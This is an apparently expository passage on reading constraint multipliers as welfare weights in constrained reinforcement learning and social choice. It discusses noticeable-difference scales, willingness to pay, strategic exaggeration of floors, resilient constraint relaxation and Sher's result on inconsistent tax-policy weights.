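The proposal relies on the limits of human perception. In an example from Duncan Luce, a coffee drinker cannot tell a cup with n grains of sugar from one with n + 1, whatever n is, but can easily tell a cup with no sugar from one with thousands of grains. If person i prefers x to y only when uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) exceeds a threshold δᵢ, then the number of thresholds between two outcomes measures how strongly the person prefers one to the other.

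Argenziano and Gilboa's main axiom, Consistency, requires society to prefer a change to one person's bundle of goods, with everyone else's unchanged, if and only if that person prefers it. If the change raises person i's utility by exactly one threshold, δᵢ, the person is on the edge of noticing it, so society must be on the edge of preferring it. Society's utility must therefore rise by exactly one threshold of its own, whoever the person is and however much the others have. Adding up such steps gives a weighted sum in which person i's utility has a weight of 1/δᵢ.

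To express a multiplier on this scale, we multiply it by the party's threshold. If party 1 notices changes of 0.5 units or more and party 2 notices changes of 0.1 or more, their multipliers of 0.5 and 2 become weights per noticeable step of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Party 1 now has slightly more weight.

Argenziano and Gilboa point out that the scale fits common intuitions about need. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the office, while a colleague who walks easily may not. The scale also compares only gains and losses, so nobody has to decide whether one person's misery is as bad as another's.

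The rule fits other cases badly. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing an exquisite bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices a much greater difference between the bottles, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better one. Many people would find this unfair, because the connoisseur probably developed that sensitivity by drinking good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that a model with several periods could account for the layperson's chance to learn.

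The economist Ng, who derived a similar result in 1975, points out that Consistency is convincing only if there are no public goods and people care just about their own bundles. A shared policy is like a public good. In the four-action problem, V₀ + V₁ + 2.5V₂ + 0.5V₃ is 14 under every policy, so no change of policy can affect one party alone. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their bundles. This makes the axiom more general, but choices about private goods are then not enough to calculate the weights.

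Applying the scale to multipliers raises two further difficulties. A party's value is an expectation over random outcomes, and counting noticeable steps may not capture the party's attitude to risk. Psychologists also usually define a noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time, and choosing another percentage could change the ratio between two people's thresholds.

### Willingness to pay

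Money is the most familiar common scale. Suppose that party 1 would pay $100 for one more unit and party 2 would pay $1,000. Then $100 worth of benefit has a weight of 0.5 for party 1 and 0.2 for party 2. If party 2 lost its savings and could pay only $100 per unit, its weight per $100 would rise to 2, even though neither the policy nor party 2's needs had changed.

Counting everyone's dollars equally favours the rich, as in the dispute over Negishi weights. Argenziano and Gilboa describe the weights implied by a market as "one dollar one vote". They criticise markets for accepting existing inequality, not for creating it.

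Money is still useful for finding trades that benefit both sides. Suppose a unit of the operator's value is worth $300. The last unit of party 1's guarantee costs the operator 0.5 units, or $150, and party 1 values it at $100. Both would gain if party 1 sold a little of its guarantee back to the operator for $125 per unit. The last unit of party 2's guarantee costs the operator $600, but party 2 values it at $1,000, so selling it back would not benefit both. Neither calculation compares one party's welfare with another's. Ng argues that efficiency should generally decide specific issues, which would make such comparisons unnecessary for those issues.

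### Who sets the floors

Even on an agreed scale, the weights would depend on where the floors are set. If party 1's floor is 5.5 instead of 4, its multiplier doubles from 0.5 to 1. The multiplier is the same whether the floor rose because of a new law, a study of what households need or a better negotiator.

The parties have an incentive to exaggerate if the designer asks them what they need. By claiming a floor of 5.5 instead of 4, party 1 gains 1.5 units, while the operator and party 3 lose 1 each. Party 3 could protect itself by claiming a floor of 3 instead of 2, and the operator would then lose another 0.5. If the claims keep rising, eventually no policy can meet them all.

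A party can also exaggerate its needs without changing its floor. Suppose party 1 understates its rewards by 20%, reporting 6.4 from B and 3.2 from D. To bring its reported value up to 4, the decision-maker has to choose B 62.5% of the time, which gives the party an actual value of 5. Under a weighted sum, a party has the opposite incentive, because overstating its rewards gives it more influence.

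Argenziano and Gilboa argue that noticeable differences are harder to manipulate. People who pretend to notice less than they do receive less weight, and nobody can detect differences that are too small for their senses. But Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that a healthy employee could claim that climbing two steps is a huge mental strain. A common solution is for a planner to judge people's needs instead of asking them, as societies do when they provide medical treatment to the sick. Floors could follow public criteria in the same way, although somebody would still have to choose the criteria.

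### Relaxing floors according to their price

Designers often do not know in advance which floors are achievable or what they will cost. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the algorithm adjust the floors while it searches for a policy. The designer supplies provisional floors bᵢ and a convex function h(s) that gives the cost of lowering each floor by sᵢ. The problem is then to choose both the policy and the reductions to

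maximise V₀(π) − h(s) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ − sᵢ for every party i.

It pays to keep lowering a floor as long as the operator gains more than the relaxation cost rises. At the solution, the two rates are equal for each floor that has been relaxed:

∂h/∂sᵢ = λᵢ.

Ding and colleagues call this balance a resilient equilibrium. They prove that one exists under mild conditions and that the reductions are unique if h is strictly convex. The idea comes from supervised learning, where *Resilient Constrained Learning* adapts requirements during training. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasting errors and notes that the original limits become soft constraints.

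Suppose the penalty for relaxing the floors in the four-action problem is 2(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²). Setting each marginal penalty equal to its multiplier gives 4sᵢ = λᵢ, so party 1's floor falls by 0.125 (about 3%) and party 2's by 0.5 (half). Party 2's floor falls more because its multiplier is larger.

With this method, the units affect the policy itself. If party 2's rewards are measured in the finer units and the formula for h stays the same, the party's floor falls by only 0.05 of those units, or 0.005 of the original ones. Ding and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't show that a unit means the same to every party.

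A cost based on proportional reductions avoids this problem. With h equal to 10 times the sum of (sᵢ/bᵢ)², the floors of parties 1 and 2 both fall by 10% whatever the units, here to 3.6 and 0.9. By choosing h, the designer now makes a value judgement about whether equal percentages are fairer than equal treatment of units.

The method can also reward exaggeration. Suppose party 1 claims a floor of 6.5, which is incompatible with party 2's floor of 1. With the original quadratic cost, the floors become 6.25, 0.375 and 1.875. Party 1 gets nearly its full claim, while party 2 loses more than half of a floor that was achievable before party 1 raised its claim. If party 1 had claimed only 4, it would have received 3.875.

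In one of Ding and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to spend as much time as possible in one area and minimum amounts of time in two others, but no policy could meet both minimums. The algorithm produced a policy that ignored the main area until the minimums were relaxed, after which the robot covered all three. The method can therefore produce a sensible compromise when minimums conflict, but the experiment had no competing stakeholders who could object to that compromise.

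### Rights and prices

A floor may express a right, such as a household's right to enough electricity for heating. One objection to reading multipliers as welfare weights is that a right cannot be exchanged for any amount of something else, so it makes no sense to say that party 2's right has a weight of 2.

The reply is that a multiplier measures how much the operator gives up to honour the right, and is not a recommendation to trade the right away. Suppose A becomes worth 20 to the operator instead of 10. The floors still require the same mix of 25% A, 50% B and 25% C, but the multipliers rise from 0.5 and 2 to 1.75 and 4.5. The operator now gives up more to meet the floors, but the parties still receive what they were guaranteed. A decision-maker with fixed weights of 0.5 and 2 would switch to always choosing A, leaving parties 1 and 2 with nothing.

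This example supports both sides. A floor can protect a right even when violating it becomes more profitable, but a welfare weight misdescribes the reason for protecting it. The reply also fails if the designer then uses the multiplier to decide how far to lower the floor, as in the resilient method.

Sher (2024) makes a similar point about libertarian views of taxation in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*. People who believe they are entitled to their pre-tax income think taxation is wrong because it violates that entitlement. Giving extra weight to the welfare of people who paid more tax does not capture this belief.

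Sher suggests adding a separate term for the moral cost of violating entitlements. People's preferences do not determine this cost. The relaxation cost h could serve as this term for floors. Unlike an absolute right, such a term allows violations when the benefits are large enough. It can also favour a tax policy that violates fewer entitlements even if it makes everyone worse off by their own preferences. Sher accepts this and argues that anyone who takes rights seriously may have to give up some satisfaction of preferences.

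### Weights that depend on the policy

Saez and Stantcheva use dollar weights to judge small tax reforms. The weights can reflect fairness or entitlement as well as need, and there is no overall objective. Sher's main result concerns whether any consistent ranking of tax policies could agree with all of these local judgements.

In a simple example, a country has three equally large regions, and earning an income of z takes effort equivalent to a loss of z²/2. The weights are libertarian, so people who pay more tax have higher weights. Sher compares two policies:

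| | East Coast | Interior | West Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid under policy 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tax paid under policy 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

People who pay 0.5 pay it as a fixed sum. They earn 1 and are left with 0 after subtracting the tax and their effort. People who pay nothing face a tax rate of 100%, so they don't work and also end up with 0. Everyone is therefore equally well off under both policies, which raise the same revenue. One policy can also be changed gradually into the other without anyone gaining or losing along the way, so the weights imply that the two are equally good.

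A small transfer from the East Coast to the West Coast makes things worse under policy 1, because the East Coast pays more tax and has the higher weight. The same transfer makes things better under policy 2, because the West Coast has the higher weight. But the two policies with the transfer are again equally good for everyone. The ranking is therefore circular, since policy 1 is better than policy 1 with the transfer, which is as good as policy 2 with the transfer, which is better than policy 2, which is as good as policy 1.

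Sher proves that this problem is general in a model where taxes depend only on income and utility depends on consumption minus the cost of effort. The local judgements fit a consistent ranking if and only if the weight on each type of person depends only on that type's utility. Any other weights produce cycles, even among policies that are very similar and raise the same revenue. Sher calls the consistent weights "structurally utilitarian", but ideas of fairness can still influence how they vary between types of people.

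A fixed list of multipliers can't produce such a cycle, because it ranks all policies by the same weighted sum. But that ranking always favours the policy the multipliers came from. In the quarter-circle problem, the operator gets cos θ and the other party gets sin θ. If the other party's floor is 0.6, the operator gets 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75. If the floor is 0.8, the operator gets 0.6 and the multiplier is about 1.33. The next table compares the two outcomes using each multiplier as the other party's weight.

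| Weight on the other party | Operator 0.8, other party 0.6 | Operator 0.6, other party 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.67 |

Each outcome scores at least as high as any other under its own weights, as any constrained optimum does. An operator who used the current multipliers to evaluate a proposal for much higher floors would therefore never find it better than the existing policy.

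Recalculating the multipliers at every step does not help. Because each multiplier is a shadow price, the weighted gain and loss from a small increase in a floor cancel. Every small move along the frontier is then neutral by these weights, and adding up the moves would imply that all outcomes on the frontier are equally good.

Judging a large change requires an objective that covers the whole range of outcomes. For example, the sum of the logarithms of the two values ranks the two outcomes in the table equally and puts both below the equal split at 45°, where each party gets about 0.71.
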